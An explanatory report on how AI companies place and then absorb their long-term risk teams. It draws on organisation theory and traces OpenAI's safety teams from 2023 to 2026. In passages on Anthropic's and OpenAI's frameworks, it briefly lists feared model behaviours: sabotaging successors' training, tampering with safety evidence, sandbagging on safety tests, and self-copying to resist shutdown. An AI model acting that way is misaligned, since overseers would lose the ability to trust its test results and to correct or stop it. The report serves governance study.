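# Long-term risk teams inside AI companies: where they sit and why they get absorbed

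## What a long-term risk team does and where it can sit

The companies that build the most capable AI systems employ some people to study dangers that today's products do not yet pose. These staff study, for example, whether a future model could guide a small group through making a biological weapon, or whether it could pursue goals its makers never intended and hide them. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google DeepMind and Anthropic (the maker of Claude) have all had teams for such questions.

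Many of those teams did not last. OpenAI alone set up several between 2023 and 2026 and then broke them up or merged them. This is not obviously bad, since researchers may influence a model more when they sit next to the engineers building it than when they work on a separate floor, and a team can keep its name and office while nobody consults it. These changes should be judged by whether somebody still does the work, with enough computing power and standing for it to make a difference.

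### Inside a frontier developer

A frontier developer, a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, broadly resembles any other large software firm. OpenAI had roughly 4,500 employees in July 2026, according to an organisation chart for the news site The Information (Palazzolo, 2026). A research department designs and trains the models. Product teams turn them into chatbots, coding tools and services for other businesses, and a revenue department sells those products. Policy staff deal with governments and new laws. Security staff guard the model weights, the long lists of numbers that training produces, because a thief who copies them has the model. A board of directors oversees the company and can replace the chief executive.

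Nearly all of this depends on compute, the capacity of the specialised chips that train, test and run models, and there is rarely enough. Sources told Fortune (2024) in May of that year that OpenAI managers budgeted compute at quarterly meetings, and that researchers who needed more in between could ask for "flex" compute. They said senior managers routinely turned down such requests from the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future systems much more capable than people. Research as a whole can also lose compute to products. When an image generator became a sudden hit in March 2025, OpenAI moved compute from research to keep the product running. Its president, Greg Brockman, called this "sacrificing the future for the present" in remarks that Gizmodo quoted. A long-term risk team inside research therefore competes with other researchers for compute, and customer demand can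 reduce the amount available to all of them.

Launch dates add a different pressure. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) puts the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days, based on 2024 figures, so a two-month safety study would take up more than half of it. The pace has since risen, at least at OpenAI, where chief research officer Mark Chen told staff in a July 2026 memo seen by WIRED that the company was training models much faster and that release cycles had shortened greatly. Launch dates seem to be set by bargaining between departments. Fortune reported in October 2024 that Mira Murati, who had just announced her departure as OpenAI's chief technology officer, was often caught between the research and technical teams she oversaw and commercial teams eager to ship.

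### The work, and its neighbours

A long-term risk team, whatever the company calls it, works on risks from AI systems more capable than those now on sale. Some members work on alignment, the problem of getting a model to reliably do what its developers intend. Others forecast which dangerous abilities may appear and design tests for them in advance.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its published rules on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, shows how far ahead long-term risk teams look. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. One threshold concerns models that could replace the company's entire staff of research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that plausibly double the pace of AI progress. Another concerns models that could sabotage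 the training of their successors and tamper with the evidence about their safety. Work on these risks is easy to postpone because no customer is waiting for it.

Content moderation is a different job from long-term risk work. OpenAI (2025) described "platform safety" teams that write its usage policies, monitor models in use, and act against violations. Safety testing of a finished product is also separate. Shortly before a model is sold, testers check whether it refuses dangerous requests and withstands users who try to trick it. AI ethics teams mostly deal with harms that present systems already cause, such as discrimination or loss of privacy. Anthropic makes similar distinctions on paper, leaving concerns other than catastrophic risk to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts.

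In practice, the boundaries between these teams are loose. OpenAI's platform staff pass what they learn to the safety teams that work on the models themselves. The line between long-horizon work and product testing also moves over time. A test of whether a model could help build a biological weapon starts as research into a hypothetical danger, then becomes a routine check before each release once models come close to having that ability. Gomez and colleagues note that recent models have crossed developers' thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which triggered stronger protections. A risk team's subject can therefore become part of product safety even if no one has neglected the team, and it may then be sensible to move its staff to the groups that ship models. The company would still need someone to look for the next unfamiliar danger.

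### Seven places to put it

The table gives the main possibilities, with an arrow pointing from each group to whoever stands above it or whom it advises.

| Position | Sketch | What the people there can do on their own authority |
|---|---|---|
| Separate research team | team → its own head → chief executive | choose their questions and spend their own budget |
| Unit inside research | team → research head → chief executive | choose methods, within the research head's priorities |
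| Unit inside product or policy | team → product or policy head → chief executive | test products, draft rules, repair faults before a launch |
| Advisory group | senior staff from several departments → executives | recommend a launch, more tests or stronger safeguards |
| Board committee | executives → committee → full board | question executives and demand evidence |
| Outside trust | board → trustees | elect and remove some of the directors |
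| Company founded for the purpose | whole firm → board | set the firm's priorities, as far as its funding allows |

Companies combine these options. Only a team with researchers can discover anything new about future systems. A committee or trust has more power but no researchers of its own, so it relies on information from others.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a cross-functional group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. OpenAI explained when it updated the framework that the group can support a launch, ask for further evaluation or call for stronger protections. Executives make the final decision to approve or reject its recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions.

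Anthropic has put its main safeguards in its board and legal form. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial stake and can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. That purpose does not determine which teams get computing chips next quarter. Anthropic also has products to sell, and its risk researchers still need a place on the organisation chart.

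### Three lines of defence

Banks have long faced the problem of employees who profit from a risk also judging how large it is. Many banks divide these duties under a scheme called the three lines of defence. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Jonas Schuett, 2022) explains how AI companies could adopt it.

The first line is the people who create the risk and remain responsible for managing it. In an AI company these are the research leads and product managers, and the chief technology officer or chief scientist above them. The second line is specialists in risk management, law and compliance. They help, monitor and challenge the first line, and a chief risk officer is responsible for the whole process. The third line is internal audit, a permanent unit that checks whether everyone else's risk management works and reports to the board instead of the executives.

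It is not clear where a long-horizon team belongs in this scheme. Technical safety, ethics and policy teams seem to belong in the second line, but Schuett observed that they rarely see risk management as their job, and he thought companies should probably not assign it to them. He preferred that large technology firms expand the duties of their existing risk departments, and that smaller laboratories create a risk team or give the task to named people. He has a point about these teams, since a researcher who has spent a year devising a safeguard is part of the first line for that safeguard and not its best judge. But Schuett also pointed out that existing risk departments worry mostly about matters such as lawsuits and reputation. They would need a lot of help to argue with a research lead about whether a model is hiding its aims.

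His later paper, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023), concerns the auditors. Using public information, he found that frontier developers seemed to have no chief risk officer, board risk committee or internal audit function. Non-executive directors work part-time and know mostly what the executives choose to tell them. Auditors could give these directors an independent account. The auditors could check whether the company keeps to its safety framework and whether its model tests are sound, since the people who build a model often run the tests on it. They could also receive reports from employees who fear retaliation.

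Schuett conceded that audits might delay a release by weeks or months, that executives find informal ways to influence auditors, and that few people know both auditing and AI. Gomez and colleagues proposed that auditors could examine the models, the technical systems around them, or the company's governance, including the rules on who may override a safety check. They rated governance audits the cheapest and least disruptive. Governance audits are also the most relevant to a risk team's survival, because an auditor could establish who took over the team's duties after a reorganisation, though the auditor would not do the team's research.

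Schuett found no high-quality study showing that the scheme reduces risk. In a 2015 survey he cites of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation followed it. The evidence for internal audit alone is slightly better but still modest. In one survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, but the sample was small and the survey measured impressions. Critics of the scheme say that second-line staff sit too close to the profit-makers and come to share their appetite for risk. They also say that when several people are in charge, each may count on the others. The criticism about closeness applies equally to a long-horizon team inside a research department.

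### Absorption and its forms

In this report, a long-term risk team is absorbed when it stops being a separate unit and its people or duties move to groups with other main goals. Absorption takes several forms, and some do more damage than others.

The simplest way for a long-term risk team to end is dissolution, in which the company closes the team and its members leave or join other projects. OpenAI's Superalignment team ended this way in May 2024.

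When a risk team is merged under a research head, the team may stay almost intact while the managers above it change. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* describes a case from July 2026. OpenAI's safety teams began reporting to Mia Glaese, whose title changed from vice-president of research to vice-president of research and safety, so one person now weighs both concerns. If she cares about safety, the safety researchers have an ally with a say over how the company builds its models, though they no longer have a leader whose only job is to argue their side.

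A team split up by subject is harder to classify. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from new models, and had given areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied having disbanded it. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) cites a spokesperson as saying that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety. The two accounts describe much the same reporting structure. If those leaders work mainly on catastrophic risk, little has been lost beyond the shared name, though there may now be nobody responsible for a danger that fits none of the subjects. If they work mainly on the next release, it is fair to say the team was absorbed.

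Finally, a company can convert a team into a one-person role. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI moved seven employees to other teams and named their leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". The team had existed since 2024 to promote the company's mission of making advanced AI benefit all of humanity. A one-person role is fragile because it ends when its holder leaves. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the chief futurist among the departures by August 2026.

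### Four measures of preserved capacity

Counting closed teams would treat all these cases the same. Four measures distinguish them better, though they can give conflicting results for the same reorganisation.

The first is continuity of people and agenda, meaning that the same researchers, or successors of similar skill, still work on the same questions a year later. Job titles are weak evidence either way. An alignment researcher who now spends the week tuning how the next model refuses requests is no longer working on the original agenda, even if still at the company.

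Assured resources are compute, staff positions and money that a research or product head cannot take back at the next quarterly meeting. A promise of resources provides that assurance only if it specifies an amount and a period, and somebody can enforce it. Otherwise, a team with a generous public pledge may be no better off than one that has to ask for flex compute.

Embedding risk staff, which means placing them inside the teams that build or ship models, may well give them more influence over release decisions than keeping them in a separate team. In a release decision, a company decides whether a model may be trained further, used internally or sold. Risk staff may hear of the decision afterwards, supply evidence for it, make a formal recommendation, or have the power to stop it. Researchers in a separate team can have excellent evidence and still hear of the decision only after it is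 made.

The last measure is whether the team has access to someone above the managers who gain from a launch. Who qualifies depends on the company. A product head gains from sales, a research head gains when the department's model ships, and a chief executive with a share offering ahead may gain more than either. On a strict reading, only directors or trustees without a large stake qualify. Schuett's auditors would have this access by design. A head of safety who reports to a vice-president of research has it only if the company also lets them go directly to the board.

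## Explanations from economics and organisation theory

Economists and organisation theorists have described pressures that would weaken a long-term risk team, and could lead managers to close or merge it, even in a company whose executives sincerely want it. They were writing about schoolteachers, chemical plants and hospitals, so their ideas apply to AI companies only by analogy. The analogy is useful when it produces predictions that can be tested against dated records, such as budgets, promotion rules and resignations.

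### Rewards for what managers can count

Economists call an employer the principal and a worker the agent, and much of their theory concerns how far pay should depend on results. In older models the agent had a single task, so a larger reward led to more effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an agent with several tasks, where pay also affects how the agent divides attention among them. Critics of paying teachers by test scores had already made the same point, arguing that teachers would stop teaching creative thinking and drill students on whatever the exam covers.

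Suppose a research manager has ten hours to divide between launches and foresight, meaning work on dangers that future models might pose. The company can count launches but not foresight, because nobody may know for years whether a warning was right. Suppose also that each is worthless without the other, so that the value to the company is the hours on launches multiplied by the hours on foresight. An even split gives 5 × 5 = 25. On a fixed salary, the manager has no reason to prefer either task and will go along with the company's wish for an even split. If the company then adds a bonus for launches, the manager earns more by moving hours from foresight to launches, so all ten hours go to launches. The manager may even work two extra hours to earn more of the bonus, but the value is then 12 × 0 = 0.

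In Holmstrom and Milgrom's version of this case, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus. The result depends on the assumption that neglecting the unmeasured task destroys all the value. A company that expects to lose only a little by neglecting foresight may do better to pay the bonus and accept the loss.

They also derived a formula for tasks that compete only partly. If the company can measure launches without error, the best bonus for an hour of launch work is:

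value of a launch hour − (value of a foresight hour × foresight hours lost per extra launch hour)

Suppose an hour of launch work is worth $100 to a company and an hour of foresight work is worth $150. If each extra launch hour displaces half an hour of foresight, the company loses $75 of foresight, so the bonus for that launch hour should be $25. If it displaces 0.8 of an hour, the loss is $120 and the bonus should be minus $20. A company that cannot sensibly fine people for launching should then pay no launch bonus, even though it can count launches perfectly.

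The paper then considers how to divide many small tasks between two equally able workers. Each task should have one owner, because rewarding two people for the same uncertain result exposes both to luck, and the employer has to compensate both for that risk. The easily measured tasks should go into one job and the hard-to-measure tasks into the other. The person with the measurable job gets strong incentives and works harder, while the other gets weaker incentives and a lighter load. In a frontier developer, the equivalent would be a separate risk team on fixed salaries, alongside product teams with bonuses. This is probably the best argument economics offers for structural separation.

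Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that an employer who cannot reward good work directly can instead forbid activities that compete with that work. They were thinking of personal business on company time, and they assumed that a complete ban is easier to enforce than a limit. A frontier developer could apply this by forbidding managers to borrow risk researchers for a launch.

Holmstrom and Milgrom cited evidence about pay and employment. Electronics firms tended to employ their own salespeople, rather than use independent agents, where individual sales were hard to measure. Fast-food franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales, while managers of very similar company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive tied to sales or profit. Both patterns fit the theory, but neither concerns the survival of a team. Holmstrom and Milgrom also conceded that their model exaggerates how freely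 an employer can sort tasks, since an employer can't always separate producing something from producing it well.

If risk teams are absorbed because launch work is easier to measure than risk work, risk staff should shift towards launch work when their bonuses and promotions depend on launches. This shift should begin before any formal reorganisation. Colleagues doing similar research under different promotion criteria should shift less. If both groups shift equally, these incentives are not the cause.

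### Results that come late or stay invisible

Long-term work can lose out to short-term work even if nobody receives a bonus. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, contrasted exploration, the search for new possibilities, with exploitation, the refinement of what an organisation already does. The two compete for the same money and time. The benefits of exploration come later and less reliably than those of exploitation, if they come at all, and they often go to a department other than the one that did the work. Success at familiar work also builds skill, which makes further success more likely and unfamiliar work less attractive. A company that learns sensibly from experience can therefore end up exploring too little.

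March illustrated part of the problem by simulating an organisation with 50 people, a reality of 30 yes-or-no facts, and a set of official beliefs he called the organisational code. In each round, people adopt some of the code's beliefs, and the code shifts towards the majority view among people whose beliefs are more accurate than the code. Eventually everyone holds the same beliefs, some of which may be false. The final beliefs were more accurate when people adopted the code slowly, because the code can improve only while somebody still disagrees with it.

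He then gave every fact a 2% chance of reversing in each round. With a fixed staff, the code's accuracy rose for a while and then fell to the level of guesswork. Giving each person a 10% chance of being replaced per round prevented the collapse, although recruits knew less on average than the people who left. The benefit came from the recruits' different beliefs, and March warned that recruits who already shared the code would help much less. So a wave of resignations from a risk team need not be a disaster, and it matters less than whether the company hires successors who are willing to disagree with it.

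Long-term risk research and speculative work on new training methods are both exploration, so both should shrink if exploitation is crowding out exploration. If a company cuts its risk team while expanding speculative research on capabilities, crowding out cannot be the main cause of the cut.

However, March also calculated that when many organisations compete for first place, a gamble with a small chance of a brilliant result can be worth more than a solid average performance. That may protect adventurous capability research in a crowded race, but it does much less for risk research, which mainly prevents disasters. Preventing disasters helps a competitor avoid finishing last but does not improve its chance of finishing first.

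The success of preventive work is also hard to see. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, drew on more than a dozen case studies of improvement programmes in industries such as cars, chemicals and semiconductors. In their model, output depends on how many hours people work and how well the production process runs, and the process deteriorates unless people also spend time maintaining and improving it. A manager who is behind on a target can raise output at once by cutting that time, but the damage appears later and output falls again. The manager then pushes harder and cuts more, a cycle Repenning and Sterman called the capability trap.

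Managers in the trap tend to overestimate how much their staff had been slacking. Suppose a manager presses each person for six more productive hours a week. People find two hours by taking shorter breaks and four by quietly skipping training and improvement work. The manager sees six extra hours and concludes that all six had been slack, three times the true amount. Over time the company promotes people who rescue late projects, and they favour others like themselves.

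At the chemicals company Du Pont, plants that adopted a preventive maintenance programme cut direct maintenance costs by an average of 20%, while costs at 23 comparable plants rose by 7%. A member of the team behind the programme nevertheless expected the company to take people away as soon as problems became rare. Company-wide cost cuts later weakened the programme and limited its spread.

A neglected pump eventually breaks, which shows that it needed maintenance. A frontier AI developer may get no such evidence about a catastrophic risk before the catastrophe. This could make the trap harder to escape in AI, but it also makes it difficult to tell a team that prevented trouble from one that had no trouble to prevent. If risk teams are cut because their successes are invisible, the cuts should come in quiet periods or when deadlines slip, and funding should return after a visible incident.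 Cuts straight after a serious safety failure would be evidence against this explanation.

### Compute budgets and patrons

A team can also lose its resources through a series of decisions that each look reasonable. Under quarterly compute budgets like OpenAI's, a two-year research programme goes through eight budget rounds. If it has a 90% chance of keeping its share in each round, independently of the others, its chance of avoiding a cut in all eight is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. This can happen even if everyone thinks the programme is important, because in any given quarter some other project has a nearer deadline or a paying customer.

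This explanation has less research behind it than the others. March mentioned that managers compete for internal resources and promotion, but his calculations concern competition between organisations. Holmstrom and Milgrom cited other work on how decision procedures divert effort from production to office politics. Frequent reallocation probably does the same, because it gives every team leader a reason to keep lobbying. A fixed share, such as the 20% of compute that OpenAI pledged to its Superalignment team in 2023, would remove that reason if the company kept to it.

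If budget rounds cause these teams to close, a team's compute should shrink before it closes, and shrink fastest when chips are scarce. Teams that need few chips, such as those doing theory or writing policy, should outlast teams that train models. A team that still has its full compute allocation when it closes must have closed for another reason.

Sometimes a team depends on one senior person who believes in its work, defends its budget in meetings that the team's head does not attend, and can persuade good researchers to join. If that person leaves or falls out with the chief executive, the team keeps its staff and duties but has nobody to argue for it. The promotion habits that Repenning and Sterman described would make a sympathetic successor less likely, because people promoted for rescuing late launches may see little point in a team that doesn't do that work.

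Some programmes manage without a patron. At BP's oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, an equipment specialist, a training supervisor and an engineer championed a new approach to maintenance in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, but managers tolerated this because they had played a training game in which costs rose before they fell. Eventually 80% of employees took part, and the programme continued after BP announced that it would close the refinery. The average time between pump failures rose from 12 months to 58, and another company bought the plant. Wide support among the staff seems to have taken the place of a patron. But a team studying future AI systems usually can't measure its benefits as soon as the refinery could measure its savings.

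If losing a patron causes a team to close, the team's resources should hold steady until the patron leaves, and closure should follow within months. If the team had already lost its compute, the patron may have resigned because of its decline.

### Teams kept for appearances

All of these explanations assume that the company wanted the team to do something. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argued that organisations often create a department because outsiders expect a respectable organisation to have one. The department makes the organisation look legitimate, so investors, customers, courts and governments are more willing to trust and fund it, whether or not the department improves anything. The paper's examples include safety departments and No Smoking signs. The signs help an employer avoid charges of negligence even if nobody enforces the rule.

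Meyer and Rowan thought that when the official structure gets in the way of daily work, organisations decouple the two, so the department stays on the chart and the real work goes on without it. Managers keep the department's goals vague, leave coordination to informal contacts and avoid inspections that would expose the gap between structure and practice. Staff may still act in good faith and work hard behind the scenes to make things function. Meyer and Rowan take no position on whether such organisations serve society well.

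Decoupling explains why teams survive without influence better than it explains why they close. A company that keeps a risk team for its reputation has reason to preserve the team's name and publications even as the team loses compute and influence. It has reason to close the team only if outsiders lose interest, or if something else reassures them just as well, such as a published safety framework or a new board committee.

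The best test of decoupling is what changes after the team is gone. If release decisions take as long as before and involve the same checks, the team was probably already decoupled from them. Resistance to the kind of internal audit that Schuett proposed would be another sign. The decoupling explanation would not fit a team that had delayed releases in a company that let auditors examine the team's influence. Meyer and Rowan offered propositions and examples, many from schools and hospitals, but did not test the propositions.

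### The case for moving risk work to the builders

The case that absorption often makes a company safer is as serious as the case that it is a loss. On this view, specialists who work far from the people building the systems learn too little and have too little influence.

Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch's 1967 article *Differentiation and Integration in Complex Organizations* is the classic study of how departments should divide and join their work. The podcast Talking About Organizations discusses it as part of the contingency school, which holds that the best structure depends on an organisation's circumstances. Differentiation means that departments develop their own goals and ways of thinking, and integration means that they still work together. According to Antoine Buteau's *Lessons from Paul R. Lawrence and Jay W. Lorsch*, the successful firms had a great deal of both, and the people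 who connected departments owed their influence to knowledge rather than formal position. A risk team that rarely meets the model builders is differentiated but poorly integrated, and it will struggle to acquire the knowledge that would give it influence.

Repenning and Sterman studied car and electronics engineers, and found that in every organisation they routinely hid serious design problems from managers for fear of punishment. Engineers at one company called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club", because everyone overstated their progress and hoped that someone else's problems would come out first. Another company appointed "compliance managers" to enforce its new development process. A separate risk team at an AI company that relies on progress reports would hear of a dangerous result late, and if engineers see its members as enforcers, they have another reason to keep quiet.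 A risk researcher who helps run the training can see the result the same day and propose a change while it is still easy to make.

Some safety work also cannot be handed to a different group. A manager cannot ask one engineer to train a model and another to make sure the first trained it carefully, just as a factory cannot fully separate output from quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledged this limitation in their argument for separate jobs.

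The case for embedding risk work in product teams becomes stronger as dangerous capabilities arrive and research questions turn into routine checks, as with biological weapons. The developer then also needs filters in the product and engineers on call when a filter fails. The results of these tasks can be counted, and the people who know the code can often do them best. Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning about job design implies that a task that has become easy to measure belongs with other measurable tasks, so a risk team that loses its subject to a product team in this way may have succeeded.

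Their bonus formula can also favour embedding. Suppose contact with new models makes foresight easier, so that each hour of launch work leads the research manager to do an extra 0.2 hours of foresight. With the same values as before, the best launch bonus rises from $25 to $130 an hour. This increase depends on launch work making foresight easier for the person doing it. If the two only compete for that person's time, the earlier result still holds.

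March's simulation suggests that the main danger of embedding is that people who spend every day with a product team may soon adopt its beliefs and then have nothing to teach it. The most accurate organisations by far were those in which individuals were slow to adopt the organisation's shared beliefs, and those beliefs changed quickly in response to individuals, so the simulation does not favour isolation either. A company might come close to this by seating risk researchers with the builders and having someone outside the product group set the researchers' pay and promotions.

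If absorption is an improvement, it should happen one subject at a time, as each danger becomes practical. The staff who move should influence releases earlier and more often than before, and someone should still study dangers that no current model poses. A company that moves everyone at once, including the people working on distant risks, cannot defend the decision on these grounds.

### Telling the explanations apart

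All of these explanations are easy to apply after the event. Suppose a team loses compute in the quarter before a launch, its patron resigns a month later, and its members soon join product groups. Launch bonuses, the attraction of quick returns, budget rounds and the loss of a patron would all fit, and the company could add that the work had matured. If the team had survived without influence, decoupling would have fitted instead. Repenning and Sterman built their model from two programmes at a carmaker and then saw the same dynamics in almost every organisation they studied. The trap may be that common, but a model that fits nearly every case is also hard to refute.

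Several causes can also act at once and reinforce one another. For example, launch bonuses make product heads compete harder for compute, and scarce compute makes a patron more valuable to a risk team. Looking for a single cause of a closure may therefore be a mistake. The order of events is more informative, and so are comparisons between teams in the same company that differed in one respect, though there are too few frontier developers for many such comparisons.

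Insiders' accounts help establish the order of events, but their explanations of causes need to be treated with care. Repenning and Sterman described a well-known tendency to blame people's character for problems created by the system around them. Departing researchers could blame a chief executive for an outcome that quarterly budgeting would have produced under any chief executive, and executives could just as easily blame a team's failure on difficult members.

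The table sets out what to look for in the records.

| Explanation | Records that would support it | Records that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal measurement | Staff whose promotion depends on launches drift to launch work first | Staff drift equally under different promotion criteria |
| Exploitation crowds out exploration | Risk research and speculative capability research shrink together | Only risk research shrinks |
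| No credit for prevention | Cuts come in quiet periods or after missed deadlines; money returns after incidents | Cuts come straight after a serious safety failure |
| Repeated budget rounds | Compute falls before closure, most when chips are scarce | The team closes with its allocation intact |
| Loss of a patron | Resources hold until the patron leaves, then closure follows within months | Resources fall well before the patron leaves |
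| Unit kept for legitimacy | The team keeps its name but lacks influence; release decisions stay the same after it closes | The team has delayed or changed releases |
| Embedding improves safety | Subjects move one by one as dangers become practical; staff influence releases earlier | Everyone moves at once and nobody studies distant risks |

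## OpenAI's risk teams from 2023 to 2026

More is publicly known about OpenAI's risk teams than about those of any other frontier developer, partly because OpenAI reorganises often and partly because reporters have followed its safety staff closely. Since 2023 it has had at least five units concerned with the risks of its present or future models. Three of them, Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment, no longer exist. Safety Systems still does, and OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree about whether Preparedness does.

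### 2023: teams for near and distant dangers

In 2023 OpenAI divided its safety work by how capable the models were. Safety Systems, under Lilian Weng, dealt with models already on sale and the ways people might misuse them. Preparedness dealt with the most capable models then in development. Superalignment dealt with systems much more intelligent than people, which nobody had built yet. On paper this was a good division, because one team could hand a danger to the next as it became more immediate.

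OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 and pledged it 20% of the company's compute. The team's goal was to solve, within four years, the main technical problems of controlling a system more intelligent than its makers. Jan Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who was also chief scientist and a director, so the team had unusually direct access to the company's leadership. That access weakened in November 2023, when Sutskever and three other directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever lost his board seat. Superalignment kept its goal and its compute pledge.

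OpenAI then formed the Preparedness team in October 2023 under Aleksander Mądry, a computer scientist from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The team's job was to forecast dangerous abilities in new models, test for them and plan protections. In December OpenAI published the first version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which set the rules for this work. The newsletter Obsolete, which dates the team's founding to December, lists the subjects covered: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

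### 2024: two closures and a new team

The Superalignment team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in mid-May 2024, and OpenAI closed the team the same week. Leike publicly complained about the company's priorities as he left. OpenAI said it would spread the team's work across its research groups.

Responsibility for alignment passed to John Schulman, another co-founder. He left for Anthropic in August, according to Obsolete, so within three months the work had lost its original leaders and their successor. That month Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the staff working on long-term risks had left. This was one person's estimate, and Kokotajlo was a critic who had called the AI race "reckless". OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and believed in its scientific approach to risk.

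In July 2024 OpenAI moved Mądry, the head of Preparedness, to research on AI reasoning, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela replaced him. The team survived the change, unlike Superalignment two months earlier. One likely reason is that Preparedness had recurring work, because OpenAI had promised to test each major model under the framework.

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised on how well prepared the company and the rest of the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people at most intellectual work. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024, and OpenAI closed the team. According to Fortune (2024), Brundage said the team's economic research would go to Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist, but did not specify where the other staff would go. It is unclear who, if anyone, took over the question of whether OpenAI itself was ready for AGI.

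A month before that closure, OpenAI had set up another team, Mission Alignment. Altman announced on 25 September 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead it, the same day that Mira Murati and two senior researchers announced they were leaving, according to Platformer. The team's task was to promote the company's mission of benefiting humanity, whereas Superalignment's researchers had been trying to work out how to control very capable systems. The label "successor to Superalignment" is therefore misleading, though TNW later used it and Gizmodo said the new team seemed to be one. What remained of the technical work had gone to the research groups in May.

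Weng also left in 2024, to help found the company Thinking Machines Lab. Johannes Heidecke, who had joined OpenAI as a safety analyst in 2021, took over Safety Systems. By the end of the year, none of the four people who had led the three teams in 2023 still held those jobs.

### 2025: the Preparedness Framework and the people who apply it

In a February 2025 account of its voluntary commitments, OpenAI still listed a Preparedness team. It also listed safety and alignment research teams, which worked partly on systems that would keep following human intentions as they became more capable, a subject close to Superalignment's. The list is evidence that OpenAI still considered this part of its work, but it does not show how many people worked on it.

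The second version of the *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets out what Preparedness was for. OpenAI there counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or caused economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. For an ability to become a "Tracked Category", which OpenAI measures in every major model, it has to meet five conditions:

- There is a plausible path from the ability to severe harm.
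- OpenAI can measure the ability with tests that closely track the harm.
- The harm would be severe by the definition above.
- People could not already cause it, on that scale or at that cost, with the tools available in 2021.
- The harm would be immediate, or impossible to put right once under way.

Three subjects qualified: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to speed up AI research. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. In biology, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. OpenAI must then have strong safeguards in place before it sells the model. A model reaches Critical if it can help an expert create a dangerous new agent, or can itself carry out the whole process with laboratory equipment. OpenAI must then apply the safeguards during development too, and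 must halt further development until it has specified which safeguards would be adequate.

For self-improvement, High means the model helps OpenAI's researchers as much as if each had a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One sign of Critical would be a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace continuing for several months.

The framework also has "Research Categories" for abilities that worry OpenAI but fail at least one of the five conditions for tracking. They include a model's ability to underperform deliberately on safety tests, to copy itself and resist shutdown, or to undermine the safeguards around it. OpenAI promised to study these abilities further but did not set High and Critical thresholds for them. Measurability is one of the five conditions, so the dangers that are hardest to measure get less routine attention. Holmstrom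 and Milgrom's theory would predict the same of a company that rewards measurable work, but OpenAI also has a legitimate reason, because a threshold is of little use if nobody can measure whether a model has reached it.

The list of subjects had changed since 2023. OpenAI had split "model autonomy" into self-improvement, which it now tracked, and two other abilities that it would only research. It also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the research list. It removed persuasion from the framework's main categories, and Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI still lists manipulation as a risk in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet Californian and European rules, but it calls its approach to the subject exploratory and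 prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand.

The Safety Advisory Group oversees the framework, while staff do the research. Staff write a threat model, an account of how a given ability could lead to severe harm, for the group to review and approve. They then test models during development and before release. If a model reaches a threshold, the group recommends safeguards to the executives. The group can make it awkward for the executives to go ahead without its support, but the framework gives it no power to stop them.

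In April 2025 OpenAI told Obsolete that it had recently restructured its safety organisation and put "all governance" under the Safety Advisory Group. The group's chair was Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years. The restructuring separated the people who measured a model's abilities from the people who recommended what to do about the results. It also meant OpenAI could later rearrange or close the Preparedness team without changing the framework's formal steps.

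By then Candela had stepped down as head of Preparedness. Candela wrote about becoming an intern three weeks earlier on a team working on healthcare uses of AI, after years in management. A spokesperson said Candela had been closely involved in preparing the new framework and would "probably" stay involved in preparedness in some capacity. OpenAI published the framework on the day Obsolete asked about the change.

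Nobody seems to have held the title of head of Preparedness for the next ten months or so. Altman advertised the post in December 2025. The Safety Advisory Group could still make recommendations, but Preparedness had nobody of its own to argue for staff and compute while, by OpenAI's own account, the work was becoming more important. OpenAI had written in the new framework that its models had so far been safe in the tracked areas because of their limitations, and that this would soon stop being true. It expected to need company-wide planning and coordination beyond what measuring the models' capabilities required.

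### Early 2026: a chief futurist and a new reporting line

OpenAI closed the seven-person Mission Alignment team around the start of February 2026, after 16 months. Achiam's new job as chief futurist lasted about five months. He told colleagues in early July that he was leaving after nine years of safety research, WIRED reported.

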